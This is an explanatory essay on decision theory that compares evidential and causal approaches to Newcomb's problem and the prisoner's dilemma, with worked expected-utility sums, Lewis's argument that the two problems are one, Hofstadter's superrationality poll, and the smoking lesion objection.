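# Non-causal decision theories, control of the past, and whether cooperation between rational agents yields morality

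## Two agents, one choice each: the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. On the most familiar approach, an agent should pick the act whose effects it expects to be best. On non-causal decision theories, an agent can also have reasons for an act that go beyond its effects. Suppose an agent must decide whether to cooperate with an exact copy of itself, and neither can influence the other. The copy will almost certainly do whatever the agent does, and on a non-causal theory that can be a reason to cooperate.

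Most of the argument about such theories relies on two puzzles. The prisoner's dilemma comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Newcomb's problem comes from philosophy and concerns an agent whose choice someone has already predicted. In a well-known argument, the philosopher David Lewis treats them as one problem, though they look different.

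### Goals, utility and dominance

Instrumental rationality means choosing well given one's goals, so a miser and a philanthropist can be equally rational. Decision theorists represent an agent's goals by a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. They represent its beliefs by probabilities. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if the agent performs the act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality is that an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility.

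Suppose a student is deciding whether to study for an exam. Passing has a utility of 10 for her, and the effort of studying lowers her utility by 2. Her chance of passing is 80% if she studies and 30% if she does not. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6, and not studying has 0.3 × 10 = 3, so she should study.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* uses the same situation to show how an argument from dominance can fail. One act strictly dominates another if it gives a better result in every possible state of the world. The student might reason that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail, so she should not study. This argument fails because studying makes passing more likely, so she cannot treat whether she passes as fixed when comparing her options. Dominance is a safe guide only when the states do not depend on the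 act, and much of the dispute over non-causal theories concerns what "depend" should mean here.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, where they had two colleagues play it a hundred times. The mathematician Albert Tucker later supplied the story, in which a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and invites each to confess. A prisoner who confesses alone goes free while the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole, and if both stay silent, both serve a token sentence. Each is better off confessing whatever the other does, yet both do worse if they both confess than if they both stay silent.

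Game theorists call staying silent "cooperating" and confessing "defecting". A game is a prisoner's dilemma when its payoffs follow a particular order, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) writes as T > R > P > S. T is the temptation to defect alone, R the reward for mutual cooperation, P the punishment for mutual defection, and S the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone. The sums below fit that order, and all later discussion of the dilemma here relies on them.

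| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent cooperates** | $1,000,000 each | Agent $0, other $1,001,000 |
| **The agent defects** | Agent $1,001,000, other $0 | $1,000 each |

Each agent gets $1,000 if it defects, plus $1,000,000 if the other player cooperates. Since an agent's own choice affects only the $1,000, defection strictly dominates cooperation: it pays $1,000 more whatever the other player does. The same holds for the other player, so two players who follow dominance get $1,000 each, when they would have received $1,000,000 each if both had cooperated.

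Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices where no player could gain by changing its own choice alone. If both players cooperate, either could gain $1,000 by defecting instead. Flood and Dresher thought the dilemma was evidence against treating a game's equilibria as its natural solutions.

The dollar amounts stand for utilities, so a player who cares about the other's fate does not have the preferences in the table. If both players valued each other's dollars exactly as much as their own, mutual cooperation would be worth 2,000,000 to each of them, a lone defection 1,001,000 and mutual defection 2,000. Cooperation would then be the dominant choice, and there would be no dilemma.

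Yudkowsky's *The True Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2008) gives a case in which human readers can feel the preferences the dilemma assumes. Humanity faces a being that wants only more paperclips, and the two must divide a substance that can either cure a fatal disease or make paperclips. Mutual cooperation saves two billion people and yields two paperclips, while mutual defection saves one billion and yields one. If only the humans defect, they save three billion people and the other side gets no paperclips; if only the paperclip-maker defects, it gets three paperclips and the humans save nobody. Few people would feel bound to give up a billion lives so that the other side could have two paperclips. Yet each side prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection, and dominance still leads both to defect.

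Each player also chooses only once. In a repeated game, players can punish defection in later rounds, so even a purely selfish player may cooperate. Contracts, reputations and threats can have the same effect, because they too change the consequences of defecting. The harder case is a single meeting between players who are indifferent to each other, with no communication and no aftermath.

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the other player is an exact or near copy of the agent. Nozick described a version in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), the agent and her twin know that they reason in the same way and from the same considerations, and they choose in separate rooms without communicating. The payoffs are those in the table. The agent cannot affect what her twin does, but she has every reason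 to expect their choices to match.

### Newcomb's problem

Nozick named the other puzzle after the physicist William Newcomb, who devised it. An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000, and the other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the choice. If the predictor forecast one-boxing, it put $1,000,000 in the opaque box; if it forecast two-boxing, it left the box empty. The agent knows all this. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, the predictor has been right 99% of the time.

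| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| **Take the opaque box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the same payoffs the agent faces in the prisoner's dilemma, with the prediction in place of the other player's choice. Two-boxing dominates, since it pays $1,000 more whether the opaque box is full or empty. But nearly everyone who one-boxes leaves with $1,000,000, while nearly everyone who two-boxes leaves with $1,000. Nozick presented the case as a conflict between dominance and maximizing expected utility, two principles that had seemed to agree.

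### Two ways to calculate expected utility

The clash arises because "the probability of a state if the agent performs the act" has two readings. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will land heads too, but it doesn't cause the next toss to land heads. An act can likewise be evidence for a state without causing it.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells an agent to choose the act that would be the best news, counting everything the act is evidence for. Its formula uses ordinary conditional probabilities:

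EU(A) = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ | A) × U(A & Sᵢ)

Here A is an act, the Sᵢ are the possible states of the world, and U(A & Sᵢ) is the utility of performing A in state Sᵢ. P(Sᵢ | A) is the probability the agent gives to Sᵢ, supposing that it in fact performs A. This is defined as P(Sᵢ & A) divided by P(A), so the formula gives no value for an act the agent is certain it will not perform.

Causal decision theory (CDT) tells an agent to choose the act whose effects are best in expectation, holding fixed whatever the act cannot cause. Robert Stalnaker proposed one version in a letter to Lewis in 1972, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in print in 1978:

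EU(A) = Σᵢ P(A > Sᵢ) × U(A & Sᵢ)

The expression A > Sᵢ stands for the conditional "if the agent were to perform A, then Sᵢ would obtain". When the act has no influence on the state, the probability of this conditional is simply P(Sᵢ), the same for every act. Lewis later gave a formula without such conditionals. In it, the agent averages over hypotheses about how the things it cares about do and do not depend causally on its acts:

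EU(A) = Σᵢ P(Kᵢ) × U(A & Kᵢ)

Each Kᵢ is one such hypothesis. Stalnaker's and Lewis's formulas give the same answer in Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma. EDT and CDT give the same answer in the exam case, where studying is evidence of passing because it helps to cause it. EDT and CDT differ when an act is correlated with a state that it does not cause.

In Newcomb's problem with a 99% reliable predictor, a follower of EDT reckons as follows:

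- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

Each choice is strong evidence about what the predictor foresaw, so the opaque box is more likely to be full if the agent takes only that box than if the agent takes both. An agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) therefore takes only the opaque box.

A follower of CDT starts with some probability that the box is full and uses it on both lines, because neither choice can alter the contents. If that probability is 1%, the sums are:

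- One-boxing: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $0 = $10,000.
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

Two-boxing has an expected payoff $1,000 higher than one-boxing whatever probability replaces the 1%. At 99%, for example, the expected payoffs are $991,000 for two-boxing and $990,000 for one-boxing. A follower of CDT can therefore choose to take both boxes without an opinion about what the opaque box contains.

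The same arithmetic applies to the twin prisoner's dilemma. If the twin is an exact copy who is certain to choose as the agent does, EDT values cooperating at $1,000,000 and defecting at $1,000, so an agent who follows EDT cooperates. An agent who follows CDT and gives the twin a fixed 1% chance of cooperating expects $10,000 from cooperating and $11,000 from defecting, so she defects. Two copies who follow EDT therefore get $1,000,000 each, while two who follow CDT get $1,000 each. Defenders of CDT accept these totals but deny that they show anything wrong with defecting, since each twin would have been $1,000 poorer if she alone had cooperated.

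### Lewis's argument that the problems are one

That the sums coincide is no accident. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argues that a prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner. Lewis retells the dilemma so that defecting consists in taking a transparent box with $1,000 in it, and declining the thousand causes the other prisoner to receive $1,000,000. Three statements then describe each prisoner's position:

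1. I can take $1,000 or leave it.
2. I may also receive $1,000,000, but nothing I do now has any effect on whether I receive it.
3. I will receive the million if and only if the other prisoner does not take the other thousand.

Newcomb's problem shares statements 1 and 2 but replaces statement 3 with "I will receive the million if and only if someone predicts that I will not take my thousand." Lewis reconciles the two versions by removing features of the prediction that make no difference to the agent's decision.

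The prediction in Newcomb's problem could be made before the agent's choice, at the same moment, or even afterwards, provided the agent had no influence on it. Making it beforehand is one way to guarantee this. A computer could run the forecasting process and trigger the payment automatically, so no one needs to form a belief about what the agent will do. The problem requires only that the million depend on a process whose outcome could support a prediction.

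One such process is to simulate the agent by building a replica, putting it in a replica of the situation and seeing what it does. The condition becomes "I will receive the million if and only if my replica does not take its thousand." The replica might be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer, or something much less exact. Lewis observes that the most readily available replica of a person is another person in the same predicament. If the replica is the other prisoner, the condition becomes statement 3 again.

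An ordinary stranger is a poor replica of the agent, so it matters how good a replica must be for the argument to work. Let a be the probability that the other cooperates given that the agent cooperates, and b the probability that the other defects given that the agent defects. Under EDT, the value of cooperating is a × $1,000,000, and the value of defecting is (1 − b) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Cooperating has the higher value when a + b is greater than 1.001, or equivalently when the average of a and b is greater than 0.5005. Lewis states the general threshold for this average as (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million.

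This is barely better than a coin toss. If the agent thinks the other player has a 51% chance of matching its choice, whether it cooperates or defects, EDT assigns an expected payoff of $510,000 to cooperating and $491,000 to defecting. At exactly 50%, the figures are $500,000 and $501,000, and EDT, like CDT, favors defection. The threshold is low largely because the million is a thousand times the thousand. If r were one half, the average would have to exceed 75%.

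Lewis concludes that anyone who holds a view about one problem thereby holds a view about the other. Someone who one-boxes because one-boxers usually get the million reasons like someone who cooperates because cooperators usually meet cooperators. Lewis favored taking the thousand in both cases, however reliable the predictor and however similar the prisoners. The equivalence doesn't settle which choice is right, but it makes Newcomb's problem harder to dismiss as a fantasy, because prisoner's dilemmas are common in real life. Whether real players are alike enough to meet even a low threshold is a separate question.

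The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Susan Hurley and José Luis Bermúdez as arguing that the two puzzles differ significantly. One reason to doubt that they are the same problem is that an agent certain of facing a perfect copy can rule out the two outcomes in which the players choose differently, and it is then no longer obvious that the agent faces a dilemma. This objection is strongest for perfect copies. If the players are only 51% likely to choose alike, all four outcomes remain possible, and EDT and CDT still disagree.

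### Rational cooperation and morality

If the two problems are the same, the argument for cooperating in a single meeting succeeds if and only if the argument for one-boxing does. The main question for the rival decision theories is whether such cooperation can be rational for agents who are indifferent to each other. Besides EDT and CDT, the candidates include functional decision theory, which has an agent choose as if setting the output of a procedure that its twin also runs. Because Newcomb's predictor has already acted, a defense of one-boxing can lead to the stranger claim that a choice gives the agent some control over the past.

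It is unclear whether this kind of cooperation would amount to morality. The philosopher David Gauthier, who placed the prisoner's dilemma at the center of a theory of ethics, hoped to show that rational agents would accept moral constraints whatever they wanted. But the twin who cooperates to receive a million dollars need not care what happens to the other twin.

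## The causal view: defect, even against a copy of yourself

Most specialists in decision theory think an agent should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and the same reasoning leads an agent to defect against its twin. They accept that one-boxers and cooperators usually end up with more money. But they argue that when the agent chooses, the million is already either in the box or not, and the agent can only decide whether to add $1,000.

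### The dominance argument

The case for two-boxing relies on dominance reasoning, which requires that the agent's choice have no effect on whether the opaque box is full. Newcomb's problem meets this condition, though the exam case did not. Followers of EDT reject the argument because they allow dominance reasoning only when the act is not even evidence about the state, and in Newcomb's problem it is strong evidence.

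*Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) quotes a version by the philosopher James Joyce that has no boxes. On a Monday, a psychologist stops someone on her way to the bank and offers her $1,000. He explains that on Friday he paid $1,000,000 into her account if he expected her to refuse, and nothing if he expected her to accept. The payoffs match those in Newcomb's problem, but it is harder to feel that turning down the $1,000 could do her any good, because whether she received the $1,000,000 was settled on Friday.

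Defenders of CDT also imagine a friend who can see into the box. A column in Scientific American (1974) describes a box that is transparent on its far side, with someone staring into it for a week before the agent chooses, and concludes that this does not seem to change the problem. A watcher who wants the agent to do well will hope the agent takes both boxes, whatever she sees. The agent then leaves with $1,001,000 if the box holds $1,000,000, and with $1,000 instead of nothing if it is empty. Her advice would be the same in either case, so the agent doesn't need to hear it. Likewise, a friend who had watched the twin choose would want the agent to defect, whichever choice the twin had made.

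The friend illustrates a principle that Greene takes from Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve, that an agent should take an option now if it can tell that the option would look best whatever it learned. Greene points out that the principle only requires an agent to choose the same way whether the boxes are open or closed. Someone who would leave the $1,000 behind even while looking at a full box can accept the principle and still one-box. The example is more awkward for followers of EDT, who take one box when they cannot see inside but both when they can.

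### Managing the news

In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis traces the dispute to two different kinds of conditional, which can both be true. One-boxers are moved by the thought "if I take one box I will be a millionaire", and two-boxers by the thought that if they took only one box, they would be $1,000 poorer than they will be after taking both.

The second is a counterfactual, and Lewis evaluates it by holding the past fixed, a practice that Arif Ahmed's bets on the past challenge. On a "backtracking" reading, one instead reasons from the act to what must have come before it. For example, if the agent took one box, the predictor would have foreseen this, so the box would be full. Lewis accepts only the reading that holds the past fixed as a guide to choice. J. Dmitri Gallow writes in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that all the founders of CDT relied on counterfactuals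 in some form. Joyce, for one, held that to evaluate an act is "to ask what would happen were it to be done".

This is the background to the best-known charge against EDT, which Lewis makes in *Causal Decision Theory* when he writes that it commends "an irrational policy of managing the news". As Gallow explains in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, the complaint is that EDT favors acts that bring good news even when they make the world worse than the alternatives would. A one-boxer gains evidence that her box is full, but if it is full, it would also have been full had she taken both boxes, and she has given up $1,000 for the evidence.

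A one-boxer can reply that this news is worth a million dollars and is nearly always true.

### "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers, who average $990,000 to the two-boxers' $11,000, ask why two-boxers aren't rich if they are so smart. Lewis answers that "the riches were reserved for the irrational". A typical two-boxer faces an empty opaque box, so she can get nothing or $1,000, and she takes the $1,000. A typical one-boxer can get $1,000,000 or $1,001,000, and she takes the smaller sum. The one-boxer ends up richer because she had better options. An heir who wastes $1,000 every month may die richer than a careful worker who inherited nothing, but nobody would take the heir's fortune as proof of good judgment. In an imagined debate in Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, the two-boxer comes to a similar view, that the mark of rationality is the wealth an agent creates in the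 long run, not the wealth it ends up with.

Lewis nevertheless thought this reply could not force one-boxers to change their minds. He wanted to show that a good enough predictor could reward irrational choices on anyone's account of rationality, and he found that the obvious argument fails. Suppose a predictor promises the million to anyone it expects to make the choice that EDT condemns:

- If EDT condemned one-boxing, then one-boxing would be a sign of receiving the million, so EDT would recommend it.
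- If EDT condemned two-boxing, the same would be true of two-boxing.
- If EDT ranked the two equally, the predictor would never pay the million. Two-boxing would then be better by $1,000, so the two would not be equal.

Each case contradicts itself, so a follower of EDT can never expect, while choosing, that the riches will go to the choice she considers irrational. She can consistently keep treating wealth as a sign of rationality, while Lewis consistently denies that it is one. Lewis calls the result a standoff. *Richness and rationality* (2018) also defends the view that the argument from riches does not settle the dispute over CDT.

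Greene explains the standoff as a disagreement about what to test. If an experimenter varies the act while holding the prediction fixed, two-boxing always yields $1,000 more. Theories that recommend one-boxing yield far more if the experimenter instead varies the decision theory that agents follow and lets the predictor respond. Greene prefers the second test, though he does not think it vindicates EDT, whose followers also end up poor when both boxes are transparent. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz replies in *On Functional Decision Theory* that the result of such a test depends on the environment. If someone punished followers of a rival theory and offered followers of CDT excellent options, a sensible designer would build agents that follow CDT.

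The reply about better options is less convincing in the twin prisoner's dilemma, where no one rewards irrationality. A cooperator has better options because her twin cooperates, and her twin cooperates because they reason alike. Defenders of CDT can still say that each defector's choice was the best response to the other's. But each defector has poor options because the other follows the same theory.

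### How philosophers divide

David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed professional philosophers in 2009 and 2020. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020 show that 39% accepted or leaned toward taking two boxes in Newcomb's problem, 31% favored taking one, and about 31% gave another answer, such as being undecided. These figures cover 1,071 people and exclude another 714 who skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer.

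Specialists lean much further toward two-boxing. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that 73% of decision theorists favored two boxes and 21% favored one, though only 48 answered. The causal arguments may persuade those who study them most closely, or people who already find them persuasive may be more likely to become decision theorists. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

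Opinion barely changed between the surveys. In 2009, 31.4% favored two boxes and 21.3% favored one. In comparable departments in 2020, the figures were 31.2% and 20.1%. These percentages are lower than the main 2020 results because the comparison includes people who skipped the question or did not know the problem.

### How causal agents come to cooperate

A causal agent will cooperate if something changes the effects of defecting.

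Repetition can do this very cheaply. Suppose that after each round there is a probability δ that the players will meet again, and that each cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. With the payoffs in the twin prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects gains $1,000 at once but loses $999,000 in every later round, because mutual defection pays $1,000 instead of $1,000,000. The expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), so cooperating is at least as good when:

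δ/(1 − δ) × $999,000 ≥ $1,000

This holds whenever δ is at least 0.001, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of another meeting is enough to sustain cooperation between purely selfish causal agents. The argument fails if both players know which round will be the last. They will defect in that round whatever has happened before, so neither has anything to lose by defecting in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

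Reputation works similarly when the later partners are different people who hear about the defection. A contract can work even in a single meeting. If a court will fine any defector $2,000, defecting pays $1,000 less than cooperating whatever the other player does, so cooperation becomes the dominant choice. Both players would sign the contract, since it raises each player's payoff from $1,000 to $1,000,000.

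An agent can also commit itself by removing its option to defect. Someone who hears about Newcomb's problem before the predictor makes its forecast would pay up to $979,000 to be bound to one-boxing, if the predictor will take the commitment into account. The stranded traveler in Parfit's hitchhiker has a similar motive to bind herself. In a prisoner's dilemma, an unconditional commitment to cooperate is useless, since the other player can exploit it. The agent needs to commit to cooperating only if the other does, which programs can do if they can read each other's code.

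Schwarz suggests a different design, a causal agent that cares about others. In his version of the twin case, each prisoner serves one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. A prisoner who minds her clone's sentence as much as her own wants to minimize their combined years. If the clone stays silent, the total is two years if she also stays silent and ten if she confesses. If the clone confesses, the total is ten either way. She therefore has a reason to stay silent and none to confess. Schwarz thinks such an agent would do well in a world like ours, where Newcomb problems almost never arise. But this design changes what the prisoner wants, so it does not show how agents indifferent to each other could cooperate.

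### Why a causal agent would rewrite itself

Editing its own decision procedure would be the most thorough way for an agent to commit itself. Suppose a causal agent learns on Monday that it will face two Newcomb problems on Friday. One predictor scanned the agent last week and has already prepared its boxes, and the other will scan it on Wednesday. Both predictors are right 99% of the time.

If the agent rewrites itself on Monday to one-box in the second problem, the Wednesday scan will find a one-boxer, and the agent's expected payoff will rise from $11,000 to $990,000. The edit causes the gain, so CDT recommends it. In the first problem, nothing the agent does on Monday can affect boxes that the predictor filled last week, so an edit that made it one-box there would cost it $1,000. The agent will therefore rewrite itself to one-box when the scan comes after Monday and two-box when the scan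 came before, even if last week's predictor could foresee the edit.

The same division appears in the twin case. An agent that expects to be copied tomorrow will rewrite itself today to cooperate with its future copies, because they will all inherit the edit. If it was copied yesterday, both copies are now considering the same edit and will almost certainly make the same decision, but neither's decision affects the other's. Each reckons that becoming a cooperator would cost it $1,000, so both decline the edit and end up with $1,000 each.

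Some writers call the rewritten agent "son of CDT". Critics find its behavior arbitrary because it treats predictions and copies made before the edit differently from those made afterward, even though they are equally accurate. Defenders of CDT reply that the date matters because effects come after their causes. They can also recommend the edit without approving of the choices it leads to, just as someone might sensibly take a pill that makes her act irrationally for a large enough reward. Even so, a CDT agent that can edit itself will stop following CDT, and the edited agent will still defect against any copy made before the edit.

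### Could the agent be the simulation?

One attempt to rescue CDT is to argue that a causal agent would one-box without being rewritten. Suppose the predictor runs a perfect simulation of the agent and fills the opaque box if the simulation takes one box. The simulation has the same experiences as the original, so an agent facing the boxes cannot tell which of the two it is. If it is the simulation, its choice causes the box to be full or empty.

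Suppose the agent gives each possibility a probability of one half and wants the real person to end up with as much money as possible. It also thinks that the other version of itself is 99% likely to one-box, and as a causal agent it holds that figure fixed. One-boxing then works out as follows:

- If the agent is the simulation, the box will be full. The real person will get $1,000,000, or $1,001,000 in the 1% of cases where she takes both boxes, for an average of $1,000,010.
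- If the agent is the real person, the box is 99% likely to be full, which is worth $990,000.

The average of these is $995,005. For two-boxing:

- If the agent is the simulation, the box will be empty. The real person will get nothing, or $1,000 in the 1% of cases where she takes both, for an average of $10.
- If the agent is the real person, its expected payoff is $991,000.

The average is $495,505, so a causal agent one-boxes. One-boxing is better by $499,500 whatever probability replaces the 99%, and it stays better as long as the agent's chance of being the simulation is above 1 in 1,001.

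This rescue depends on how the predictor works. A predictor who relies on a brain scan or a questionnaire may never create anyone that the agent could mistake itself for. It also depends on the simulation wanting someone else to be rich. Suppose instead that the agent cares only about itself, and that a simulation never receives any money. Then only the half of the calculation in which the agent is real counts. If the agent thinks the box is 1% likely to be full, the sums are:

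- One-boxing: 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000.
- Two-boxing: 0.5 × $11,000 = $5,500.

If the box is 99% likely to be full, the figures become $495,000 and $495,500. Two-boxing is still $500 ahead, so the selfish agent takes both boxes.

This kind of uncertainty helps twins even less. Neither is a simulation whose choice settles what the other will find, and both receive real money. A twin who does not know which one she is still knows that defecting will bring her $1,000 more, whichever she is. She would have a reason to cooperate if she wanted, say, the twin in the left-hand room to be rich, since she might be in the right-hand room, where cooperating would send that twin $1,000,000. But if she cares only about herself and follows CDT, she defects.

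## The evidential view: your choice is evidence of what the other does

Followers of EDT think the twin who defects is using the wrong numbers. A causal agent who gives her twin a 1% chance of cooperating values cooperation at $10,000. But suppose she cooperates, and someone offers to buy her winnings before she learns what her twin did. She should ask for nearly $1,000,000, because an exact copy of someone who cooperated has almost certainly cooperated too. Under EDT, she should compare the amounts she would expect to win after making each choice, which are about $1,000,000 if she cooperates and about $1,000 if she defects.

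Defenders of CDT agree about what she would expect. For them, the $10,000 reflects what she believes about her twin before she acts and isn't a forecast, and only the $1,000 gap between her options matters. She is more optimistic later because she has learned something about her twin that was true whatever she did. The two sides therefore disagree about whether the evidence an act would provide is a reason to perform it.

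If the evidence your choice gives about the other player's choice is a reason to cooperate, that reason does not depend on why the two of you are alike. Lewis notes that two players might match because both are rational or because both are prone to the same kinds of irrationality.

### Hofstadter's poll

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter sent twenty friends a letter posing a one-shot dilemma, which he described in a 1983 magazine column reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter 1985). Each friend had to answer "C" (cooperate) or "D" (defect) without consulting anyone, and the answer counted as a move against each of the other nineteen. In each pairing, two cooperators got $3 each and two defectors got $1 each. If only one defected, the defector got $5 and the cooperator nothing. Hofstadter told his friends to aim only to get as much money as possible for themselves. Each would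 get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected, while a lone defector would get $95.

Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so each defector earned $43 and each cooperator $15. Several defectors gave the dominance argument. Sidney Nagel lost sleep trying to justify cooperating, but concluded that his choice would not affect anyone else's. Robert Axelrod, known for his work on cooperation in repeated dilemmas, saw no reason to cooperate in a single round. The cooperators did not reason as Hofstadter had hoped either. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather be the person swindled into buying the Brooklyn Bridge than the swindler who sold it. Another friend did not want a magazine to record him as a defector, and a third decided by tossing a coin.

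Hofstadter had wanted the players to treat the letter like a problem in arithmetic. Two schoolchildren who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, though neither influences the other. If reason alone settles what to do, all rational players must reach the same answer, so either they all cooperate or they all defect. A player who sees this need only compare the $57 each gets if all cooperate with the $19 each gets if all defect. Hofstadter calls players "superrational" if they reason this way and count on one another to do so.

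He thinks they should cooperate even if the others' answers are already in sealed envelopes. A child who corrects her own answer from 49 to 39 changes her mind about what the other children's envelopes contain, without altering what they wrote.

Superrational players might also consider choosing at random. If two players each cooperate with probability q, each expects 1 + 3q − q² dollars. This rises until q = 1, so they should cooperate for certain. Randomizing does help in another of Hofstadter's games, where any of twenty people may claim a billion dollars but nobody gets it if two or more do. If all twenty make the same choice, they get nothing. Their best shared plan is for each to claim with probability 1/20, which gives each of them almost a 2% chance of winning.

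The argument from shared rationality may establish that rational players will choose alike, but a defender of CDT can accept this and say that they will all defect. In one transcript in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), the language model GPT-5.4-mini likewise argues that both players will defect, because defection dominates and they reason alike. Comparing $57 with $19 is the right way to choose only if a player should count her own choice as evidence about what the others will choose. Superrationality therefore depends on EDT, or on some other theory that takes the link between the choices into account.

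Gary Drescher, whose book *Good and Real* defends cooperation of this kind, makes a similar argument in a 2009 talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*. If both players are certain to solve the problem correctly, they will reach the same answer. Drescher admits that this assumes perfectly rational players who know each other to be so, and regards the case of less rational players as an open question. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, prefers to rely on similarity. If two players think alike about strange problems, each one's choice is evidence of the other's, whether or not they are rational. Oesterheld doubts that this correlation is often strong between people on Earth and applies the idea mainly to agents in distant parts of the universe.

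Real groups contain people who reason in different ways. According to a comment in the online discussion *Hofstadter's Superrationality*, a player in effect chooses only for the block of players who reason as she does. Suppose this block has k members, including her, and m people outside it will cooperate anyway. With Hofstadter's payoffs, each member of the block gets:

- 3(k − 1 + m) dollars if the block cooperates.
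- 5m + (19 − m) = 19 + 4m dollars if the block defects.

For a block of k superrational players, with m players outside it cooperating, cooperating is better when 3(k − 1) is greater than 19 + m. If no outsiders cooperate, the block needs at least eight of the twenty players. If six outsiders cooperate for reasons of their own, it needs at least ten. The commenter concludes that defecting was the correct choice in Hofstadter's poll, because none of his friends reasoned superrationally, so a superrational player would have been a block of one.

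### How likely a match must be

With two players, Lewis's threshold takes a simpler form if a match is equally likely after either choice. Let p be the probability of a match. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, EDT then values cooperating at p × $1,000,000 and defecting at p × $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,001,000. Cooperating is better when (2p − 1) × 1,000,000 > 1,000, which means that p must be above 0.5005. The same steps give a formula for any prisoner's dilemma:

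p > (T − S) / ((T − S) + (R − P))

Drescher's payoffs are $99 each for mutual cooperation and $1 each for mutual defection. If only one player defects, the defector gets $100 and the cooperator gets nothing. With these payoffs, the threshold is 100/198, or about 0.505. The last row of the table shows a version of the twins' game in which mutual cooperation pays only $2,000 each.

| Game | T | R | P | S | Threshold for p |
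|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twins | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $0 | 0.5005 |
| Drescher | $100 | $99 | $1 | $0 | 0.505 |
| Hofstadter, two players | $5 | $3 | $1 | $0 | 0.714 |
| Twins, smaller reward | $1,001,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $0 | 0.999 |

The threshold is always above one half, because T − S is larger than R − P in every prisoner's dilemma. It rises as the reward for mutual cooperation shrinks toward the payoff for mutual defection, as the temptation to defect grows, and as the payoff for a lone cooperator falls.

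EDT can recommend cooperating only if the other player is more likely to cooperate when the agent cooperates than when she defects. It is not enough that the players' choices match most of the time. Suppose 95% of people defect, and the agent's choice is no evidence of what the other player will do. Their choices will match 95% of the time if she defects but only 5% of the time if she cooperates. The average is 50%, so EDT recommends defecting.

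A low threshold makes the evidential argument widely applicable, but also open to criticism. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that a real predictor could exceed the threshold in Newcomb's problem by using ordinary statistical patterns, based on facts such as a person's age, birthplace and school grades. Neal thinks the agent should clearly take both boxes in such a mundane setting, and likewise recommends defecting in the prisoner's dilemma. The intuition that one should cooperate is weaker with a stranger who is 51% likely to match than with an exact copy, but EDT treats the two cases alike because both are above the threshold.

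### The smoking lesion and the tickle defense

Critics use the smoking lesion problem, which the philosopher Brian Skyrms described in 1980, to illustrate the charge that EDT recommends managing the news. In this problem, a lesion causes people both to enjoy smoking and to develop cancer, but smoking itself does not cause cancer. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares use, 99% of people with the lesion get a fatal cancer, compared with 1% of people without it. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000.

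If everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does, EDT gives the same figures as in Newcomb's problem:

- Not smoking: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.
- Smoking: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000.

EDT therefore seems to imply that the agent should not smoke, although she would give up the pleasure without improving her health. CDT implies that she should smoke. If a twin's reason for cooperating is no better than this reason for not smoking, the twin has little reason to cooperate.

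The usual reply is the "tickle defense", which the philosopher Ellery Eells developed. The lesion must influence the agent's choice somehow, presumably by making her want to smoke. If she notices this craving (the "tickle"), she already has evidence that she has the lesion, and smoking gives her no further evidence. Suppose that 90% of people with the craving have the lesion, whether or not they smoke. The agent's chance of avoiding cancer is then 10.8% either way. Not smoking is worth $108,000 and smoking is worth $109,000, so EDT tells her to smoke.

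The defense works only if the agent notices whatever is influencing her. If the lesion affected her choice without affecting anything she could observe in herself, smoking would still be bad news, and EDT would still advise against it. Yudkowsky and Soares reject EDT but think the example is unfair to it. If everyone followed EDT and therefore abstained, smoking would no longer be correlated with the lesion. The agent's figures make sense only if other people choose differently from her and she is unsure of her own desires.

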